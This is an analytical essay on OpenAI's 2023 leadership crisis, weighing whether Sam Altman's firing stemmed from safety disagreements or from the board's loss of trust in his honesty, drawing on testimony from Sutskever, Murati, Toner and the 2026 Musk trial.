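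Zvi thinks it was more serious than that. He argues that records of Sydney's behaviour ended up in the data used to train later models, and so plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. This is hard to rule out, but any such effect came mainly from Sydney's public launch. The launch must have put far more of Sydney's remarks on the internet than the Indian test did, and Roose's conversation was on the front page of the New York Times.

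More worryingly, the test revealed faults and users complained, but Microsoft launched Bing Chat about three months later with similar faults. People usually justify a small trial as a way to find faults before a bigger release. A DSB review in November would have given OpenAI's reviewers a chance to ask about those complaints.

Applied and Research were not on opposite sides here. The dispute was between two companies, and then between a chief executive and his board.

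### The three enhancements

In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

If this account is right, Altman was wrong about two of the three approvals, and the fault was his. He might have misremembered or repeated a colleague's mistake, but a chief executive should check before telling his board that a safety body has approved something controversial. The account comes from Hagey, and Toner is presumably one of its sources. It fits a complaint quoted in *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online history of the company, that Altman gave the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI.

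How dangerous the other two enhancements were is impossible to judge from this, since the summary does not describe them or say whether OpenAI released them without approval. Perhaps they were harmless. The damage to oversight was real in any case. The directors did not test models themselves, and they relied on the DSB to do it and on Altman to tell them what it had decided. After Toner's discovery they could no longer take his word for it, and would have had to ask for the paperwork each time. (A later dispute, over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a DSB review, made this worse.)

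The two GPT-4 cases are easy to confuse with the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, an article on the 2026 trial, reports that former director Tasha McCauley testified about legal advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review before a launch in India. The article probably combines two separate events, since Zvi's list, which follows Hagey, distinguishes the Indian test from the Turbo advice.

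### A larger company and a new safety team

OpenAI had about 60 employees when Musk demanded a list of their contributions. By November 2023 it had 770, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, investors valued the company at $90 billion, and it was adding features such as plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the internet. Platformer's writer says the change gave many employees "whiplash".

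The newcomers could change OpenAI without being reckless. Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company. He also said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI before a series of departures in 2024. That was roughly one in 25 of the company's 770 employees in November 2023, a small enough share that they could lose most arguments about priorities even if they were right.

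When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then. The promise mattered because alignment researchers needed computing power for their experiments, and OpenAI also needed it to train its next model and run ChatGPT.

The team apparently did not get the resources OpenAI had promised it. Fortune described leaks to this effect in May 2024, and Leike resigned that month. According to Hetzner, Leike said it had become clear to him that management had no intention of providing those resources. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike left in anger, but as the team's leader he would have known what it lacked. He did not say in his statement how large the shortfall was. OpenAI dissolved the team after he left, and said of its general record that it was proud of providing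 "the most capable and safest AI systems".

This episode fits Hao's account better than the Indian test does, because people worried about a distant danger were competing with people who had customers to serve. But the first group was also competing with others in Research, since a scientist training a larger model might never speak to a customer and still want the same machines as Leike.

### Disagreements among the safety staff

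The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is the clearest case of a department objecting to commercial speed. The Atlantic reports that many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI had launched the model and built it into other products, and that they thought their own safety work on it had been insufficient. Some feared human extinction, but others could object simply because a model that invents facts was now in many products.

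The alignment team worried about future models and wanted more time before a release, while the trust-and-safety staff were exhausted and needed more colleagues to investigate abusive accounts after it. Meeting one group's needs, such as by giving Leike all the computing power he had asked for, would not have helped the other.

These needs could compete for money and attention, but there is little sign that the teams were enemies. Their work overlapped too much for that. Goldman points out that researchers concerned with AGI produced some of the most effective ways to stop current models from using racist language or writing malware. Former members of different teams have also taken the same side since. Steven Adler, who had led product safety, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term risks, were among 12 former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, according to Fortune (2025).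 (One of the 12, Todor Markov, said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.)

Campbell later testified at the trial as one of Musk's witnesses. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said that OpenAI had two long-term safety teams when she joined in 2021. One tried to align AI with human values, and hers worked to prepare the world for superhuman AI. She said the company gradually became more focused on products and eliminated both teams, and about half of her colleagues left OpenAI instead of taking other jobs there. Her testimony supports the view that commercial work crowded out long-term safety, but it is weaker evidence about 2023 because it covers 2021 to 2024, and the superalignment team, at least, survived until after Altman's dismissal.

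Campbell told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. In November 2023 she had signed the letter asking for Altman to return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

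## The firing of Sam Altman: a dispute over safety or over honesty?

On 16 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted on a 15-minute video call to dismiss Altman. The four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora. They told Altman around noon the next day, when he joined a call from a Las Vegas hotel expecting to see only Sutskever. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

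The decision lasted less than a week. According to the New York Times account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, about 15 executives demanded an explanation on the afternoon of the 17th and told the directors to resign that night or lose them all. On the 18th Altman's supporters gathered at his house, where Murati joined them and told the board she could no longer be interim chief. Talks to bring Altman back failed on the 19th, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear in her place. Shear was a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch and wanted AI developed slowly. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. By the next morning more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might follow the two men unless the board resigned.

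The two sides made a deal late on the 21st, and by the 22nd Altman was chief executive again, though not yet a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him.

### What the faction argument has to prove

Explaining these events as a fight between boomers and doomers takes three premises:

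1. OpenAI's leaders belonged to two camps that disagreed about the dangers of AI.
2. The directors and executives who brought Altman down belonged to the cautious camp.
3. They acted because of that disagreement.

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about the dangers. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told the New York Times that some directors saw ChatGPT's success as incompatible with creating safe AI. The newspaper also reported that all three independent directors worried that AI might become more intelligent than humans, and that Toner belonged to the effective altruist community.

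Some of the people who acted against Altman may not have been doomers. D'Angelo ran a technology company and stayed on the board that took Altman back. Murati, who had run Applied, matters here as much as the directors because she and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the decision. Toner testified to this, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

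The motive is the hardest part to establish, because the directors' beliefs alone cannot tell us why they voted as they did.

### Sutskever's memo

The most detailed known case against Altman is the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors. He opens it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had held this view at the time and had thought the right response was "Termination."

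The directors had asked Sutskever for the memo. He had already told them his concerns, and one director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

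Most of the memo's charges that OpenAI's lawyer went through with Sutskever concern management. One is that Altman told Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Others concern retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman, and the old quarrel between Dario Amodei and Brockman. Only one concerns a safety procedure, the review of GPT-4 Turbo. If Sutskever had wanted Altman gone mainly because OpenAI was moving too fast, he would probably have written more about that in a memo meant to persuade three worried directors.

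Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. His doubts therefore began by about the time of ChatGPT's launch, before the release of GPT-4 and before the summer when he was giving half his time to safety. He may already have been afraid of AI by then, but the safety disputes of 2023 cannot have started his wish for a new chief executive.

Sutskever was also waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left in 2023, which reduced the board from nine members to six. Sutskever and the three independents held four of the six seats, whereas they would have been a minority on the earlier board. They had been arguing with Altman about who should fill the empty seats, and two new directors loyal to him would have ended their majority. The board's makeup explains the timing of the vote better than any change in OpenAI's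 technology does.

The memo's weakness is that Sutskever checked very little of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He named several people in the memo whom the directors might want to interview, but he did not know of anyone who had interviewed them.

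Screenshots of messages are evidence whoever passes them on, but Murati chose which messages Sutskever saw, and he and the directors might have read some of them differently after hearing from the other people involved. Sutskever's complaint about Pachocki is stronger because he knew firsthand what Altman had told him. Although Sutskever had an interest in defending his own vote to fire Altman, he had no obvious financial reason to call him a liar, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

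### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need a review by the DSB. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. The Verge reported that she answered "No" when asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth.

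Sutskever put the episode in his memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had heard of it only "through secondhand knowledge", which he now regarded as a reason to investigate further.

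Murati's testimony is much better evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's statement herself and then checked it with Kwon. But it leaves room for a misunderstanding, because she could not know exactly what Kwon had said to Altman. If Kwon had given a vague answer, Altman may have interpreted it the way he wanted. Even then, he should have confirmed the legal advice before using it to settle a question about a safety review.

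OpenAI might have failed on safety by releasing a model without a review it needed, and Altman might separately have failed on honesty by misreporting what the lawyers said. Even if the DSB did review the model, Altman's statement to Murati was still false. And if the lawyers really had exempted the model, someone could have thought the exemption reckless without accusing anybody of lying.

Safety and honesty are connected because a safety procedure depends on people telling the truth about it. Murati needed accurate legal advice to decide whether to send the model for review, just as the directors had needed accurate reports about GPT-4. A director who feared human extinction would have found a false report especially alarming, but one who only wanted the company to follow its own rules would have objected too. Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". That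 is consistent with her example, which concerned a safety review, because she was complaining that he made it harder for her to do her job.

The directors also distrusted Altman over matters unrelated to model safety. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which follows Hagey's reporting, says that in the summer of 2023 a director learned by chance of a problem with payments from OpenAI's Startup Fund. Months later the board discovered that Altman owned the fund. The directors also worried that he was not telling them everything about a chip project he had discussed with investors in the Middle East. Their concern about who owned the fund suggests that honesty was a real issue for them rather than a pretext for acting on safety.

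### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published "Decoding Intentions", a paper for her think tank at Georgetown University. They praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had appeared to cause. Altman called her to say the paper could cause problems because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner offered to write an apology to the board.

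Altman was angry that Toner, a director, had written a paper that publicly preferred a competitor's approach to safety. Sutskever, probably the board member most afraid of AI, also disapproved, so the dispute looks less like one between a doomer and a boomer. He testified that the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it at least at one point.

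Altman's next move damaged him more. According to people who knew about the conversations, he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Toner said in 2024, as Fortune reported, that Altman had started lying to other directors to push her out.

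The directors could check this charge without relying on Murati's screenshots, by comparing what Altman had told them with what McCauley said. They might have misheard him, or he might have exaggerated a passing remark of hers, but they had better grounds for believing this charge than for much of the memo. The alleged conduct also threatened them directly, because a chief executive who could misrepresent directors to one another might be able to choose who supervised him.

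### Murati, Sutskever and the call with Anthropic

Murati and Sutskever both helped remove Altman and then asked for him back. Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Hao's book in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

Murati's testimony is a little hard to reconcile with Sutskever's. She said that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, the Khaleej Times reported. Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Perhaps she discussed it without favouring it, or favoured it until she saw the consequences. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart",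 and in either case fear for the company explains her conduct during the crisis better than loyalty to a faction does.

Sutskever gave a similar reason for his own change of mind. He testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He presumably still believed, as he had before that weekend, that AGI might be dangerous.

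That same weekend the directors considered a merger with Anthropic. A merger that made Dario Amodei chief executive would have been an obvious next step if they had dismissed Altman to put cautious people in charge of AGI. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with the Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

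Toner denied this in a public post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to say the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. On the merger, they may have been describing the same conversation differently. Toner later testified that making Amodei chief executive had been "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip*. Sutskever, who hated the idea, could easily have mistaken willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm.

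The directors also had few alternatives. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, summarising the testimony, notes that the whole executive team was threatening to resign and Murati no longer wanted the job. The directors might have turned to Anthropic because they admired its approach to safety, or simply because it had people who could run an AI company. Sutskever's opposition to a merger is more revealing. Asked why he did not want one, he said, "I just didn't want to." He had sided against Amodei in 2020, and their shared fear of AGI had evidently not reconciled them.

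### Explanations of the firing

The New York Times account of December 2023 called the dismissal the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. Yet the incidents it describes from the autumn of 2023 are mainly about status and candour. They include the quarrel over McCauley's supposed wishes and Altman's promotion of another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. (Two people said he told directors he might quit over it. His lawyer called that "categorically false".)

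Hagey gives more weight to power. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of an interview with her, she describes "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board", along with specific occasions when the directors felt misled. Her account fits the timing and Murati's role better than Hao's 2025 account, which treats much the same loss of trust as part of a contest between boomers and doomers. But a struggle over board seats does not explain why the directors cared so much who won. Some of them thought they were supervising a technology that might endanger everyone, which was a good reason to want a board independent of Altman.

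The former directors have put honesty first. Toner testified that no single incident led to the firing and described "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. In 2024 she said all four directors who fired him had concluded they could not believe what he told them. Writing in The Economist that year, she and McCauley accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* summarises their main criticism as Altman having the wrong personality to lead a company with so much potential influence. So they connected safety and honesty, because the more powerful the technology was, the less dishonesty they were willing to tolerate in the person running the company.

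The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion about the directors' motives after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. WilmerHale found that their statement of 17 November accurately gave their reasons. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

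OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The new board had business reasons to assure customers that the crisis was not about unsafe products, and it had been formed through negotiations with Altman a few months earlier. The finding is also narrow, because directors can believe that a product is safe and still worry that their chief executive misinforms them about safety reviews. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags, so safety procedures were clearly involved. But the old directors and the new board, who disagreed sharply about whether Altman should run OpenAI, agree that he was fired over a loss of trust. Their agreement is the best evidence against the claim that the directors acted because of a disagreement about AI risk.

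Beliefs about AI had more influence on how much damage people would accept. When Kwon told the directors on 17 November that they could not have a duty to let the company die, Toner replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The remark makes sense if one thinks a badly led AGI company might be worse than none. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. According to WilmerHale, the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

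### Why most of the staff wanted Altman back

Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He badly misjudged them, and the directors made matters worse by explaining so little. Their outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public, and they told the executives that Altman had lied but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. They also wanted to protect Murati as a source. Without a fuller explanation, employees traded rumours of a personal scandal or a run for office, according to Doria's summary of Hao's book. Employees had never seen the memo, so they were being asked to risk their company on the word of four directors, one of whom soon changed his mind.

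Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Nadella's offer then made it much safer to threaten to leave, since signatories could expect another job working for Altman. According to Particle, Murati testified that employees, not Microsoft, organised the letter.

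Toner has said that the staff thought they had to choose between Altman's return and the end of OpenAI, and that many were afraid to oppose him because he had retaliated against critics before. Employees could have signed out of fear, for money, out of sincere admiration for Altman or, in Campbell's case, out of distrust of Microsoft. Because there were so many possible motives, the more than 700 signatures are poor evidence that the staff were boomers, or even that they believed Altman had been honest with the board.

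### Altman's testimony and the verdict

At the trial in May 2026, Altman rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." He also told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

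These general denials do little to answer Murati's specific account of GPT-4 Turbo. If the directors had asked about such incidents in 2023, while memories were fresh, that would have been fairer to him and more useful to everyone else.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for Altman and OpenAI because Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. His claims concerned OpenAI's move away from its charitable purpose, and the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to Murati or the board. The verdict is therefore not evidence that they believed either Altman or his accusers.
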